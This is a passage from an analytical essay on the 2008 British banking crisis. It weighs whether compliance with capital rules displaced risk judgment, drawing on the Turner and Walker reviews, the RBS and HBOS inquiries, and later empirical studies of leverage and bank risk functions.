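The FSA recommended longer records and stress tests, but accepted that no formula can determine how severe a stress test should be. It also questioned whether the odds of future price movements can be inferred from past prices at all. Economic events, unlike those a physicist samples repeatedly, may not come from a fixed set of possibilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds. If finance involves uncertainty, no system of regulation will prevent every danger, and a government rescue may be the only defense against the rest.

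The FSA wrote of "false assurance" when criticizing this mathematics, which is probably the closest the Turner Review came to claiming that compliance displaced risk judgment. But banks had adopted VaR as their own standard before regulators built it into the capital rules, so the passage is little evidence of whether boards relied on VaR because it was a legal requirement.

The Turner Review judged the failure to analyze the financial system as a whole, and to act on the risks building up in it, "far more important" than any lapse in supervising an individual firm. The Bank of England had done some excellent analysis of the system, but it did not lead to action, and the FSA had concentrated on individual institutions. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank, called the gap between them "underlap".

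The FSA gave much less weight to banks' own governance. It thought a single firm could identify and offset only some risks, and that events outside their control had hurt some well-run banks. It also thought that in many other cases internal risk management had been ineffective and boards had failed to restrain excessive risk-taking. It wanted more independent risk managers, and non-executive directors with the skill and time to challenge a dominant chief executive. Only one of its 28 recommendations came under the heading of firms' risk management and governance, and it listed questions for Walker to consider.

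Turner made one observation about what bankers believed, suggesting that dominant executives tend to believe in their own strategies, which is different from believing in a capital ratio. Many top managers of firms that suffered huge losses, including Lehman Brothers, owned large amounts of their firms' shares, and several had chosen to use much of their cash bonuses to buy more. They would hardly have done that if they had expected a collapse.

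Most of the other recommendations were for better rules. The FSA wanted more and higher-quality capital, several times as much capital for trading, and requirements that would rise in booms and fall in recessions. It proposed giving liquidity the same importance as capital, with stress tests that regulators would design. Better risk measures would help most at banks that trusted such measures. For banks that exploited the risk weights, the more useful proposal was a limit on total assets relative to capital, because a bank cannot meet such a limit by estimating its risks more favorably.

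### How much difference closer inspection made

The FSA was already making its supervision tougher. It was hiring 280 more people and planned to review large banks at least every two years, challenge risky business models and assess the technical skill of applicants for senior posts. It compared supervision in four countries before deciding how much tougher to become.

| Country | Style of supervision | Banks' experience by March 2009 |
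|---|---|---|
| United States | Intensive: more than 30 staff from one agency on site at a bank of Citibank's size, with help from two others | No better than Britain at preventing failures |
| Spain | Intensive and more rule-based | Less affected so far, despite a severe downturn |
| Canada | Lighter, with far fewer supervisors per bank and less checking of individual loan files | Less affected so far |
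| Britain | Lighter: 10 to 20 staff for a major bank even after the planned increase, none permanently on site | Several failures and rescues |

Each style had one relatively good result and one bad one, so the FSA thought the success of Spain and Canada probably had other causes. Spain used dynamic provisioning, which makes banks set money aside in good years for losses in bad ones. Canada had a leverage ratio, which limited its banks' trading, and required insurance on mortgages with a deposit under 20%. Only about 2.5% of the Canadian mortgage market was subprime, compared with around 20% of new American mortgages at the peak in 2006.

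Four countries are too few to settle the question, and Spain's success did not last. In 2012 its government had to borrow from the rest of the euro area to rescue its banks. The FSA also had an interest in finding that its own model needed only moderate changes. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that a bank could be reassured by passing a more thorough inspection. It also counts against the view that rules in themselves made banks careless, because a few blunt rules seem to have helped in Canada.

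### Walker: same rules, different results

In the preface to *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker pointed out that banks in the same country, with the same markets and regulation, had ended up with hugely different results. He argued that only differences in how the banks were run could fully explain this.

This is a strong argument against blaming the rules alone. If capital rules had displaced judgment in every bank that followed them, it would be hard to explain why some did so much better than others. But "how they were run" covers everything from the quality of boardroom debate to a decision years earlier to specialize in mortgages, and luck also played a part. Walker relied on more than 180 written consultation submissions and on many discussions with directors, executives, accountants, lawyers and others. Researchers later tested the argument with data.

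The main finding was that boards' behavior had mattered much more than their organization. In the July draft of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker wrote that the step in which directors challenge the executives' proposals "was missed in some board situations". In November he wrote that it "appears to have been missed in many", describing the problem as more common but with less certainty.

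Walker wrote, even more tentatively, that some boards "may have seen risk oversight as a compliance function". He thought there had "probably" been some disclosure fatigue as well, meaning that boards felt they had done much of their duty on risk once they had published everything required.

The final report is slightly firmer in an earlier passage, which says there appeared to have been "some tendency for boards to delegate important parts of risk oversight" to the compliance function, in order to meet capital requirements as cheaply as possible. That would have shifted responsibility from the board to specialists with a much narrower job. A compliance officer can report that the bank has enough regulatory capital, but has no authority to decide that it should grow more slowly.

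In the same passage, Walker gave a rival explanation, that some shareholders and boards may have rationally decided that the high returns from borrowing as much as the regulator allowed were worth the greater risk of failure. He did not claim to know how widespread this was, but wrote that it was "undoubtedly an influence in many cases". He was therefore more confident in this explanation than in the one that banks had treated risk as a matter of compliance.

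A few paragraphs after the remark about the compliance function, Walker seems to support the opposite conclusion. He wrote that discussions during the review suggested that the critical failures at many banks had much less to do with conventional compliance and audit than with "defective information flow", poor analytical tools and a lack of insight in interpreting information and events. That sentence does not appear in the equivalent paragraph of the July draft. Some respondents had objected that the draft contained very little about audit, and Walker explained that he did not think the main failures had been audit failures.

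Both statements can be true. A compliance department might calculate the capital ratio correctly and report it on time, while the board fails to exercise judgment because it treats that report as all it needs to know about risk. Walker did not make this connection, however, and bad information can also mislead a conscientious board. The mortgage figures that senior managers at UBS saw left out the hedged positions, so even managers who cared little about the capital rules would have underestimated the danger.

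### Separating audit from risk

In many banks the audit committee had dealt with both financial reporting and risk. An audit committee mostly reviews what has already happened, checking whether the accounts are right and whether managers have carried out the board's policies. Deciding how much risk to take next requires judging what could happen, including dangers the bank has never measured. In recommendation 23, Walker asked the largest listed banks and life insurers to set up a separate board risk committee for this work.

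At a mortgage bank, for example, the audit committee could confirm that staff had stayed within the limits on short-term borrowing, while the risk committee would ask whether those limits made sense if the markets closed for three months. Walker wanted the risk committee to understand what circumstances would cause the bank to fail, and to draw on official assessments of the economy and the financial system.

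Walker argued for a separate committee partly because new accounting and legal requirements had greatly increased the burden on audit committees. He also worried that operational, technology, compliance and reputational risks would divert attention from fundamental ones, such as leverage, liquidity and borrowers' defaults. This is a boardroom version of diversion of effort. His concern is less directly about the crisis than the FSA's complaint about Basel II, because he used it mainly to explain how boards should divide their work in future.

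The committee would depend on a chief risk officer who was independent of the business units, could veto a product or transaction, and could not be removed without the board's agreement. Walker wanted this officer to explain the main issues briefly, without "a sequence of impenetrable slides". If directors could not understand a new product, the bank should delay or abandon it. Directors could also invite outside advisers to question the bank's assumptions.

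Walker had limited expectations of these changes. He doubted that stronger governance laws would have made boards foresee the sudden closure of wholesale markets, since regulators, central banks and rating agencies had not foreseen it either. He also warned in the preface that good governance would not come from "overly-specific prescription that generates box-ticking conformity". He favored a "comply or explain" approach for much of this, in which a company follows a code of practice or tells its shareholders why it has not.

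Walker's warning about box-ticking concerns rules that governments might write after the crisis. He did not report that box-ticking had caused it. His own proposals carried the same risk, because a bank could create the proposed committee, appoint the officer and publish the report without having a difficult discussion. He accepted that procedures would not be enough if the chairman was weak or the board had the wrong members.

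### What the critics said

Ashby, in *The Turner Review on the Global Banking Crisis*, a response for the Financial Services Research Forum, argued that Turner had treated the crisis too much as an economic event. Research on disasters in many industries usually traces them to an organization's culture, its structure and how its managers see risk. Insurance supervisors had reached a similar conclusion in 2002 after studying the failure of twelve European insurers. Ashby thought global savings and a sudden loss of confidence were more likely to be intermediate causes or triggers than the root cause of the crisis.

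Ashby also thought that higher capital requirements could make matters worse. People who believed that the requirements reflected a bank's risks might develop a "false sense of security" and assume that the bank had identified every danger and set aside enough capital for it. Ashby thus argued more directly than either official review that compliance can displace risk judgment, and applied the argument to the proposed remedy.

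Ashby's best evidence was the FSA's "use test". A bank could calculate its capital requirements with its own credit models only if it showed that it used them in running the business and had not built them just to save capital. Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS all passed. HBOS also got permission to use its own model for operational risk, the risk of losses from people, systems and outside events.

These cases show that a bank could pass the test and still manage risk badly. They do not show that the banks deceived the FSA, since a bank can sincerely use a bad model. The test might even do harm then, because it rewards the bank for relying on the model more widely.

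Ashby also reported anecdotal evidence that firms had put their resources where they could save the most capital. Many had much smaller teams for operational risk than for credit risk, perhaps partly because getting a credit model approved saved more capital. This account of diverted effort is more specific than the FSA's, although Ashby gave no staffing figures.

Turner wanted supervisors to look less at systems and controls and more at business models, but Ashby wanted them to keep looking at systems and controls and do it better. The FSA had praised its own reforms of insurance supervision between 2002 and 2004. Ashby pointed out that these included detailed risk management standards that the FSA had also proposed for banks and then dropped. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because insurers depend much less on short-term borrowing than banks do and might have come through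 the crisis better anyway.

Turner's answer can only be inferred, but he would probably have said that poor management explains why some banks were weaker than others, not why lending between banks dried up almost everywhere in the same month. He could also have pointed to the leverage ratio, which the FSA proposed to protect against underestimating risk. Ashby also feared that supervisors who questioned unusual banks would push all banks into the same strategy. On accounting, at least, the FSA planned to ask banks with unusual practices for their reasons, though a cautious bank might still prefer to avoid having to explain itself.

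Walker's critics were milder. Barker's *The Walker Review of corporate governance* gave the Institute of Directors' view of the July draft. The Institute welcomed most of it and agreed that more law would encourage box-ticking, already a problem under the existing code. But it considered the proposals for a risk committee and a chief risk officer "overly prescriptive" even for large banks. Barker thought the whole board should usually keep responsibility for risk, as it does for strategy, rather than hand it to a few members. The Institute suggested an annual advisory vote by shareholders on the company's risks instead.

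The Institute represented the people the new requirements would affect, but others had similar concerns. The chartered accountants' institute told Walker that too much reliance on committees could be "as dangerous as too much reliance on risk assessments made by regulators". Walker meant such a committee to improve the board's judgment, but directors who were not on it could use it as an excuse to stop exercising their own.

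In response to this concern, Walker's final report kept the risk committee but limited the recommendation to banks and life insurers in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. It also stressed that all important questions about risk were ultimately matters for the whole board. This made the formal position clear but could not ensure that the other directors would pay attention.

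Some respondents wanted Walker to go further. Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, and Peter Hamilton, a barrister, proposed that risk, compliance and internal audit should all report to a dedicated non-executive director, with the FSA in effect signing off an annual plan. They argued that people in these jobs faced personal risks when they told powerful executives the truth. Walker thought the proposal reflected "very specific circumstances". He preferred that a chief risk officer take unresolved concerns to the chairman of the risk committee or of the board, and go to the FSA only in exceptional cases.

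### Where the reviews agree and how people can overstate them

Turner and Walker agreed that regulation and boards had failed, and both wanted more capital, closer supervision and directors who would challenge executives. Turner's account better explains why so many banks got into trouble at once, while Walker's better explains why some suffered so much more than others. Explaining Northern Rock's failure requires both, because the markets it borrowed from also closed to other banks, but few had relied on them so heavily.

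Turner and Walker differed over how much a better board could have achieved. Turner wanted regulators to stop assuming that individual firms could identify and manage every risk, so he put most weight on capital, liquidity and analysis of the whole system. Walker supported tougher regulation but thought that governance failures had "contributed materially" to excessive risk-taking and that regulation could do little to change how directors behaved toward one another.

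Both reviews are easy to quote in support of a stronger claim than they made. Walker wrote only that some boards may have treated risk as compliance, and he was more confident about deliberate borrowing to the limit. Turner said plainly that Basel II had absorbed skilled people who were needed for other risks, but this was an additional point about priorities. His diagnosis gave far more weight to markets, mathematics and the neglect of the whole system.

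Neither review names a bank or cites a board paper in its passages on compliance. Those passages record what two well-informed people concluded after talking to many others. To find out whether the directors of a particular bank had taken its capital ratio or the FSA's approval as proof of safety, an inquiry would have to read the bank's records and interview the people involved.

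## 2011 to 2015: inquiries look inside RBS and HBOS

RBS and HBOS, two of Britain's largest banks, both failed in October 2008. The inquiries into them used evidence that Turner and Walker lacked. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) draws on board minutes, internal audit reports, supervisors' files, and interviews with directors and executives. The FCA and PRA, which replaced the FSA, used similar records for *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015).

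In the RBS inquiry, the FSA was judging itself as well as the bank. Two outside advisers, including Walker, checked its work, but the FSA still had a reason to blame ideas that nearly everyone had shared at the time, and it often blamed them.

### RBS and its capital ratio

The review team found no evidence that RBS had broken the minimum capital requirement from the start of 2005 until it failed. The team then estimated what the bank's capital would have been under Basel III, the stricter accord that regulators agreed in 2010.

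| RBS at the end of 2007 | Ratio | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital, as published | 11.2% | 8% |
| Tier 1 capital, as published | 7.3% | 4% |
| Common equity, estimated under Basel III | 1.97% | 4.5%, or 9.5% for the largest banks in normal times |

RBS's books showed almost £80 billion of core capital. The team deducted £52.5 billion of intangible assets, such as goodwill, and about £12 billion of other items, which left £15.4 billion. More than half of that belonged to the partners with whom RBS had just bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The team also raised risk-weighted assets from £609 billion to £783 billion, mainly because the old rules had treated trading positions as much safer than they were. Without the partners' money, core capital was 0.83% of risk-weighted assets.

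The first and last rows of the table measure different things, so the drop from 11.2% to 1.97% does not mean that RBS misreported anything. The published ratio counted several kinds of capital that turned out not to absorb losses while a bank was still operating.

What RBS said and did suggests that it mostly saw capital as a cost, although its directors could have felt safe with 11.2%. When RBS announced a £1 billion share buy-back in February 2006, its chief executive, Sir Fred Goodwin, told analysts that "we don't like carrying more capital than we need to". RBS aimed to have 25% to 30% of its Tier 1 capital in forms other than ordinary equity, while its rivals averaged 19%. Its tangible assets grew from 25 times its Tier 1 capital at the end of 2004 to 42 times at the end of 2007. In a 2005 survey, most of the investors interviewed thought its capital position "probably too tight", although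 a majority were comfortable with it a year later.

This looks more like Walker's second explanation, that some boards chose to borrow as much as the regulator allowed, than like misplaced faith in a ratio. But even a bank that chooses to hold little capital has to estimate how much it needs, and to that extent RBS still relied on a proxy. It justified the buy-back by saying that its Tier 1 ratio was above its target of 7% to 8%. It had set that target above the legal minimum, but it measured its surplus with the same risk weights as the regulators. The review team found no sign that FSA supervisors had ever considered RBS's leverage, which could have served as a check on that measure.

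### Two folders and a CD

RBS made its most damaging decision in 2007, when it led a group of three banks in a takeover of ABN AMRO against a rival bid from Barclays. A bidder in a contested takeover cannot insist on seeing the target's books, and in April 2007 ABN AMRO handed over only "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS paid mainly with borrowed money, most of it short-term, so the purchase left it with less capital for its size and more dependent on the lenders who later withdrew.

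RBS's board knew that its checks on ABN AMRO had been limited. According to the FSA, the directors took comfort from the absence of "show-stoppers" in what the checks did cover. They also relied on the Dutch central bank's and the FSA's supervision of ABN AMRO, its filings with the American SEC, its compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, rating agency reports, and Barclays' continued interest.

This is the clearest evidence so far of directors taking comfort from approval, in this case approval of another bank. None of those authorities had considered whether ABN AMRO was worth the price or whether RBS could safely pay for it with short-term debt. Nor had the FSA as RBS's own supervisor. The takeover did not need its consent, and it regarded strategy as a matter for the board. Its letter to the directors about the bank's main risks, dated October 25, 2007, specifically left out the risks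 of the acquisition. So RBS's board was relying partly on supervisors who were relying on the board to judge the deal.

Other influences had nothing to do with regulation. RBS had bought NatWest, a larger English bank, in a hostile takeover in 2000 without due diligence, and most of the surprises were pleasant. Johnny Cameron, who ran the investment banking division, told investigators that this experience "lulled us into a sense of complacency". The bank's financial advisers would earn most of their fee only if the deal went through. One former director recalled an element of "group-think" and said that, to his knowledge, no colleague had ever expressed worry about the deal.

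The FSA doubted that fuller access to ABN AMRO would have led RBS to forecast losses anywhere near those that came, because RBS was misjudging its own assets in the same way. Even so, the FSA thought that a bid on this scale with so little information could "reasonably be criticised as a gamble". If it was a gamble, the regulators' names on ABN AMRO's paperwork probably made it easier to take, but it is hard to believe that RBS took it because of them.

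### A board with its procedures in order

By most formal tests, RBS had a good board. The directors had had successful careers, the chairman followed the governance guidelines, and the board and its committees discussed the ABN AMRO bid many times. In May 2007, before RBS made its first offer, the board took legal advice on whether it had considered the bid properly.

The review team found no procedural failure but concluded there had been "substantive failures of Board effectiveness". It warned that process alone may be little more than "a box-ticking affirmation" that the right structures exist.

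The bank's internal strategy papers for its investment bank typically covered the risks of each growth plan in a single bullet point. The group risk committee, made up of executives, was poorly attended from January 2006 to April 2008, and its discussions leaned toward approving policies and looking at historical data. The bank's internal auditors found no evidence that the risks the committee did identify had been reported to the main executive committee. A committee like this still produces agendas, minutes and approved policies that an auditor can check, so it is a fairly good example of documentation in place of analysis.

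But some directors were dissatisfied with the process. In the board's review of its own performance in December 2005, a quarter of the directors disagreed that it was examining strategic issues satisfactorily, and some wanted a formal discussion of how much risk the bank should take. A year later, a third appeared dissatisfied with the board's role in strategy. Before the losses, these directors had noticed and recorded problems with how the board discussed risk and strategy, which counts against the sincere-belief reading, at least for them.

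They seem to have done little about it. When the review team asked for examples of major proposals that the board had substantially changed, the main ones were the size of an investment in Bank of China and some bonuses. The minutes may have missed some challenges, because they recorded decisions rather than arguments and, according to directors, much of the discussion took place at dinners before the meetings. After the losses began, the head of internal audit told the chairman that colleagues complained of "good news" reporting and of decisions presented to them as already made.

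The law gave directors an extra reason to care about procedure. The FSA's lawyers decided not to prosecute a case over the takeover because a bad commercial decision alone is not punishable. They would have had to show that the process behind it was clearly deficient or that no one could consider the decision reasonable. No code defined adequate due diligence, and RBS's was typical of contested bids. A complete set of meetings and legal opinions therefore protected a director from punishment better than a wise decision did. The FSA does not report that any RBS director reasoned this way, and the legal advice may have been routine.

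### How the FSA came to trust RBS

In 2004 the FSA and RBS were on bad terms. RBS was slow to answer requests and refused to let supervisors meet its non-executive directors one at a time. The FSA worried that Goodwin dominated the bank, and it could not easily find out whether the board challenged him.

The FSA made improving the relationship a priority. In 2005 it sent Goodwin, the chief executive, a draft of its main letter to the RBS board, as was normal, and accepted two changes from him that the review team thought it should have refused. One of them may have hidden from the board how concerned the FSA was about the bank's commercial property lending.

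RBS became more cooperative, and in October 2006 the FSA decided that it had dealt with its concerns about the board and Goodwin's dominance. One reason was RBS's oral report that a review of the board's effectiveness was positive and raised no material issues. If RBS meant the December 2005 review, its report left out a good deal of discontent.

The FSA then gave RBS what it called a "regulatory dividend", meaning lighter supervision in return for openness and effective controls. The number of things RBS had to fix fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. Supervisors judged the bank's managers largely by how well they engaged with the FSA's own priorities, which were Basel II and a campaign called Treating Customers Fairly. The FSA later recognized that managers' good performance on these could give supervisors "false reassurance". In this case the supervisors, rather than the bank, substituted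 compliance for a judgment about risk.

*The Turner Review* had complained in general terms about the labor that Basel II absorbed, but the RBS inquiry identified a specific decision in which compliance work crowded out other work. In 2003 the FSA published a paper admitting that its monitoring of banks' liquidity was deficient. In April 2004 it dropped its plan to consult on changes, partly because capital reform had priority. In 2006 and 2007, Basel II occupied a very large share of the FSA's specialists in bank soundness. Much of the supervisors' remaining time went to Treating Customers Fairly, which required banks to prove with extensive internal documents that they treated customers well. The FSA's board discussed 61 major topics between January 2006 and July 2007, and only one concerned the soundness of banks.

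More time might not have helped, because members of the FSA's board told the review team they had believed the financial system was becoming more stable and had assumed Basel II dealt adequately with the risks in banking. The FSA also chose to keep its supervisory teams small. Six people supervised RBS in August 2007, compared with 23 four years later. In 2005 the FSA's chairman had cited the six-person team supervising HSBC to reassure the prime minister that the FSA was not heavy-handed.

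Supervisors sometimes saw the danger. In 2005 they were worried enough about RBS's commercial property loans to consider capping its commercial lending, but decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank. Between 2007 and 2010 RBS wrote off £32.5 billion on loans, particularly in commercial property, compared with £17.7 billion on credit trading. As with the SEC and Bear Stearns, the supervisor judged the risk well but did not act on its judgment.

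### HBOS and the man in the rowing boat

Halifax, a mortgage lender, merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS. The new bank did little complicated trading. In the foreword to the HBOS inquiry, the head of the PRA called it "a simple bank that nonetheless managed to create a big problem". HBOS lent heavily to companies and property developers, expanded abroad, and paid for much of this with borrowing from the markets. Profits grew by at least 10% in all but one of the years to 2006.

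The FCA and PRA concluded that HBOS's strategy had put growth above the risks of lending and funding until it was too late to change course. They criticised HBOS for having no strategy that would let it raise capital or change its funding in time if conditions worsened, but did not blame its managers for failing to predict a global crisis. They described the board as capable but short of banking experience. The FSA had spotted several of the main risks before 2005 but failed to make the bank deal with them.

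*An Accident Waiting to Happen* (2013), an earlier report on HBOS by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, found that the group risk function had lower status than the lending divisions. It also found that successive heads of group risk lacked experience in the field and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. In a separate 2012 enforcement notice against Bank of Scotland, the FSA described a culture in corporate lending of treating risk management as a constraint on the business.

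Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at HBOS until he lost his job in late 2004, had given his account in written evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009. He said he had told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He compared himself to a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker. According to Moore, the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, dismissed him and gave the top risk job to a sales manager who had never been a risk manager.

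HBOS replied that the accountants KPMG had investigated the allegations and found no merit in them. The FSA said it had also looked into them and considered the bank's changes to its risk function appropriate. Moore objected that KPMG was the bank's own auditor. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, denied the allegations and resigned from that post. The FCA and PRA later found no evidence that he had improperly influenced the supervision of HBOS while on the FSA's board.

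It is hard to say who was right about the dismissal. Moore's warning about the pace of growth has held up better as a general concern than as a forecast of how the bank would fail, because much of his evidence concerned sales to ordinary customers, whereas corporate loans and unstable funding caused most of the damage. In its defense, the bank answered the question of whether HBOS was taking too much risk by pointing to an accountant's report and a supervisor's acceptance of it.

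Moore ran a compliance function. If his account is accurate, he exercised risk judgment well beyond what any rule required, and the executives overruled him. This is almost the opposite of a bank where compliance had replaced judgment.

The Commission's verdict on the board comes closer to that description. It called the board's governance a triumph of process over purpose, and noted that some former directors still seemed to regard it as a model. If they did, they sincerely trusted their procedures even after the bank failed. But these were procedures for running a board well, such as having proper committees and full attendance, so the directors' trust in them is little evidence of whether they thought meeting the capital rules made HBOS safe.

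### Parliament's case against the three lines

In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published its final report, *Changing banking for good*. The report said that the three lines of defense had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It concluded that the system had blurred responsibility, diluted accountability and left control staff without the status to challenge the business, and that much of it had become box-ticking.

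HBOS had all three lines of defence on paper, but its group risk function was weaker than the divisions it was supposed to oversee. The Commission called controls of this kind "Potemkin villages", meaning they were for show.

Regulators had encouraged the model. Reputability (2013), a risk consultancy's blog, noted that the FSA had implicitly endorsed it in 2003 and that the Basel Committee still described it as sound. The blog also counted four layers, because non-executive directors oversee the other three. An extra layer gives everyone below it another group to rely on. A decade later, FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for wholesale markets, still listed disputed accountabilities, siloed knowledge and excessive duplication among the model's difficulties, though it used the model to help firms examine their risk management.

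The Commission's evidence on personal responsibility mostly concerned what happened after things went wrong. It said top bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, which kept regulators from acting against individuals. The UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* makes the same charge, that senior figures sheltered behind an "accountability firewall". This was the Commission's main argument for assigning each key responsibility to a named person, which Parliament later did through the Senior Managers Regime.

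An executive who pleaded ignorance to a committee in 2012 may have understood the risk in 2006. The testimony therefore shows that responsibility was hard to pin down, but not that people stopped worrying about risk because they thought someone else was handling it. There is better evidence of that at RBS, where the board relied on ABN AMRO's regulators, and at the FSA, which relied on RBS's controls without testing them in detail. The Commission was also investigating mis-selling and the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, so its verdict on the three lines of defence covers misconduct as well as the risks that brought down banks in 2008.

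### The case for ambition

A simpler explanation is that both banks wanted to grow very fast and nobody inside could stop them. RBS's assets grew to 29 times their 1998 level in ten years. Goodwin's annual bonus depended mainly on measures such as operating profit, earnings per share and return on equity, which rises automatically when a bank borrows more. A bank that earns 0.5% a year on its assets makes a 12.5% return on its capital if its assets are 25 times that capital, and 21% if they are 42 times. A chief executive paid on that basis has a reason to run the bank with as little capital as possible, even if he understands what a capital ratio means.

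Directors denied that Goodwin bullied them, but several people told the review team that his command of detail made it difficult to raise a general worry without facts to support it. Such facts are hard to find when the worry is about something that has never happened. An adviser to the bank's training program said that it had many "hill climbers", who would carry out a strategy, but almost no "hill finders", who would question where it led.

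Comparison with other banks strengthens this case. The Basel III estimate that put RBS at 1.97% put the average of five other British banks at 5.7%. That fits Walker's point that banks under the same rules had very different results, and the ambitions of the people in charge explain the gap more easily than compliance does. But HBOS was one of the five, so a higher ratio did not guarantee survival.

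Capital rules mattered as well as ambition, because they limited how far RBS could go. The FSA calculated that under Basel III, RBS could not have paid a dividend at any time from 2005 or launched its bid for ABN AMRO. Those rules would have stopped the deal even if the board had been just as ambitious and just as unwilling to challenge its chief executive.

The exploitation reading fits RBS best, in a mild form. The bank knowingly held as little capital as the rules allowed and its investors would accept, but the FSA does not show that it chose particular risks because the rules missed them. Comfort from approval contributed at one critical moment, the bid for ABN AMRO. None of the three readings fits the HBOS evidence well. The pursuit of growth overrode the risk function there, and the directors' apparent trust in their own procedures made them less likely to notice. The crowding-out reading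 has good documentary support only at the FSA, since neither inquiry established that compliance work kept the banks' risk staff from looking at property loans or short-term funding.

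## 2008 to 2022: researchers test which explanation fits

An inquiry into a failed bank can show how its directors reasoned, but not how common that reasoning was at banks that survived. RBS's board was reassured by other authorities' supervision of ABN AMRO, and boards of healthy banks may have done similar things every year. From 2008 onward, economists, sociologists and supervisors compared larger groups of banks, including many that survived the crisis.

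The competing explanations make different predictions. If the required capital ratio didn't measure the real risk, the banks that failed should have looked about as well capitalized as the ones that survived. If judgment mattered, banks with stronger and more independent risk staff should have done better under the same rules. If bankers were gambling for bonuses or counting on a rescue, the worst results should track how bankers were paid or how large their banks were. And if nearly everyone made the same honest mistake, differences between banks should explain little about which ones did badly.

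### Risk-weighted capital and plain leverage

In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as failed because the authorities wound them up or the government had to intervene. They then tested whether the pre-crisis Tier 1 ratio (which uses risk weights) or leverage ratio (which does not) would have separated those 37 from the rest.

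Failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly in their Tier 1 ratios, but the failed banks' leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. That gap is substantial. For example, a bank with a leverage ratio of 4% has assets of 25 times its capital, while one with 5.2% has about 19 times.

The best predictor was an even cruder measure, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its total assets, which explained about ten times as much as the Tier 1 ratio did. Investors apparently had some idea which banks were weaker, even though they badly underestimated the danger to all of them.

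Other researchers got similar results with different methods. Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2013), in *Bank Capital*, studied stock returns instead of failures, for banks in many countries. They found that a bank's capital made little difference to its returns before the crisis. During the crisis, shares in better-capitalized banks did better, most clearly among the larger banks, and the link was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-weighted ratio. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, analyzed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and also found that leverage was the better predictor for large banks.

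Aikman and colleagues later tested indicators on large banks in several countries and found that simple ones, such as leverage or the ratio of loans to deposits, often outperformed more complex ones. Northern Rock's ratio of loans to deposits would have stood out, but its capital rule did not include that ratio.

For small banks, the result flipped. Haldane and Madouros repeated their test on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small and regional, of which 442 had failed since 2007. Here the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. (Yang found that both ratios mattered for smaller banks, so the contrast may be less sharp than this.)

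Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. The first is that small banks' risks may be simple enough for risk weights to capture. The second is that the leverage ratio may have lost its value because American banks already had to meet a minimum, so a bank that wanted more risk had a reason to buy riskier assets rather than more assets. If the second explanation is right, leverage may have predicted failure so well among the world's largest banks partly because many of them did not have to meet a leverage rule. Replacing one proxy with a better one might then fail, because the new proxy could also lose its value once banks had to meet it.

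Even for the largest banks, leverage was only a rough guide to which would fail. According to Haldane and Madouros, a bank would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in this crisis, but the cutoff with the fewest errors, counting both missed failures and false alarms, was around 4%. A bank could therefore have been above that cutoff and still have failed.

Banks began using Basel II only in 2007 or later, so the pre-crisis ratios in these tests came largely from Basel I's handful of fixed weights, plus the VaR models for trading books. The tests show that those measures missed a great deal. They provide little evidence about Basel II's internal ratings-based approach, which lets banks use their own credit models, although people often quote this research as evidence against it.

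Haldane and Madouros also argue that banks have too little data to estimate complicated models. They generated artificial share prices from a known formula, fitted different models to those prices, including the formula itself, and compared how well each forecast volatility. With less than about two years of data, a simple model did better than the true formula, whose extra detail mostly fitted noise. The true formula did better only with more than 400 years of data. The 1996 rules on VaR required one year.

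They found the same problem when they tried to predict failures among American banks from five indicators of capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted the model to a random sample of 100 banks, it predicted other banks' failures worse than a model that gave every bank the same chance of failing. It improved when fitted to 1,000 banks, but a single liquidity indicator still predicted failures better. This casts doubt on the pre-crisis FSA's decision to put off improving its liquidity rules, which it made partly to allow time for capital reform.

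All these results on capital are correlations. They are strong evidence that the required measure missed the risk, but they can't show whether a bank's directors sincerely trusted the Tier 1 ratio or deliberately filled the bank with assets that the rules underweighted. In either case, the bank would have a healthy ratio and too little capital.

### Banks with stronger risk functions

In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of supervisors of large financial firms from several countries, compared how those firms had fared in the early months of the crisis. The group found important differences in their exposures and losses, and suggested that firms with stronger risk management had done better. But the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money, and this may have led them to judge risk management more favorably at the firms that had avoided large losses.

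Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, got around this by scoring banks on facts recorded before the crisis. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which had 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they collected six facts from the company's filings:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
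- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- the chief risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six into an index of how strong and independent the risk function was. They measured danger by tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5% of trading days, which is 12 or 13 days in a 250-day trading year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% over the whole period.

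Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The 13% figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent differences in culture or business. A 13% reduction would lower the average loss on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

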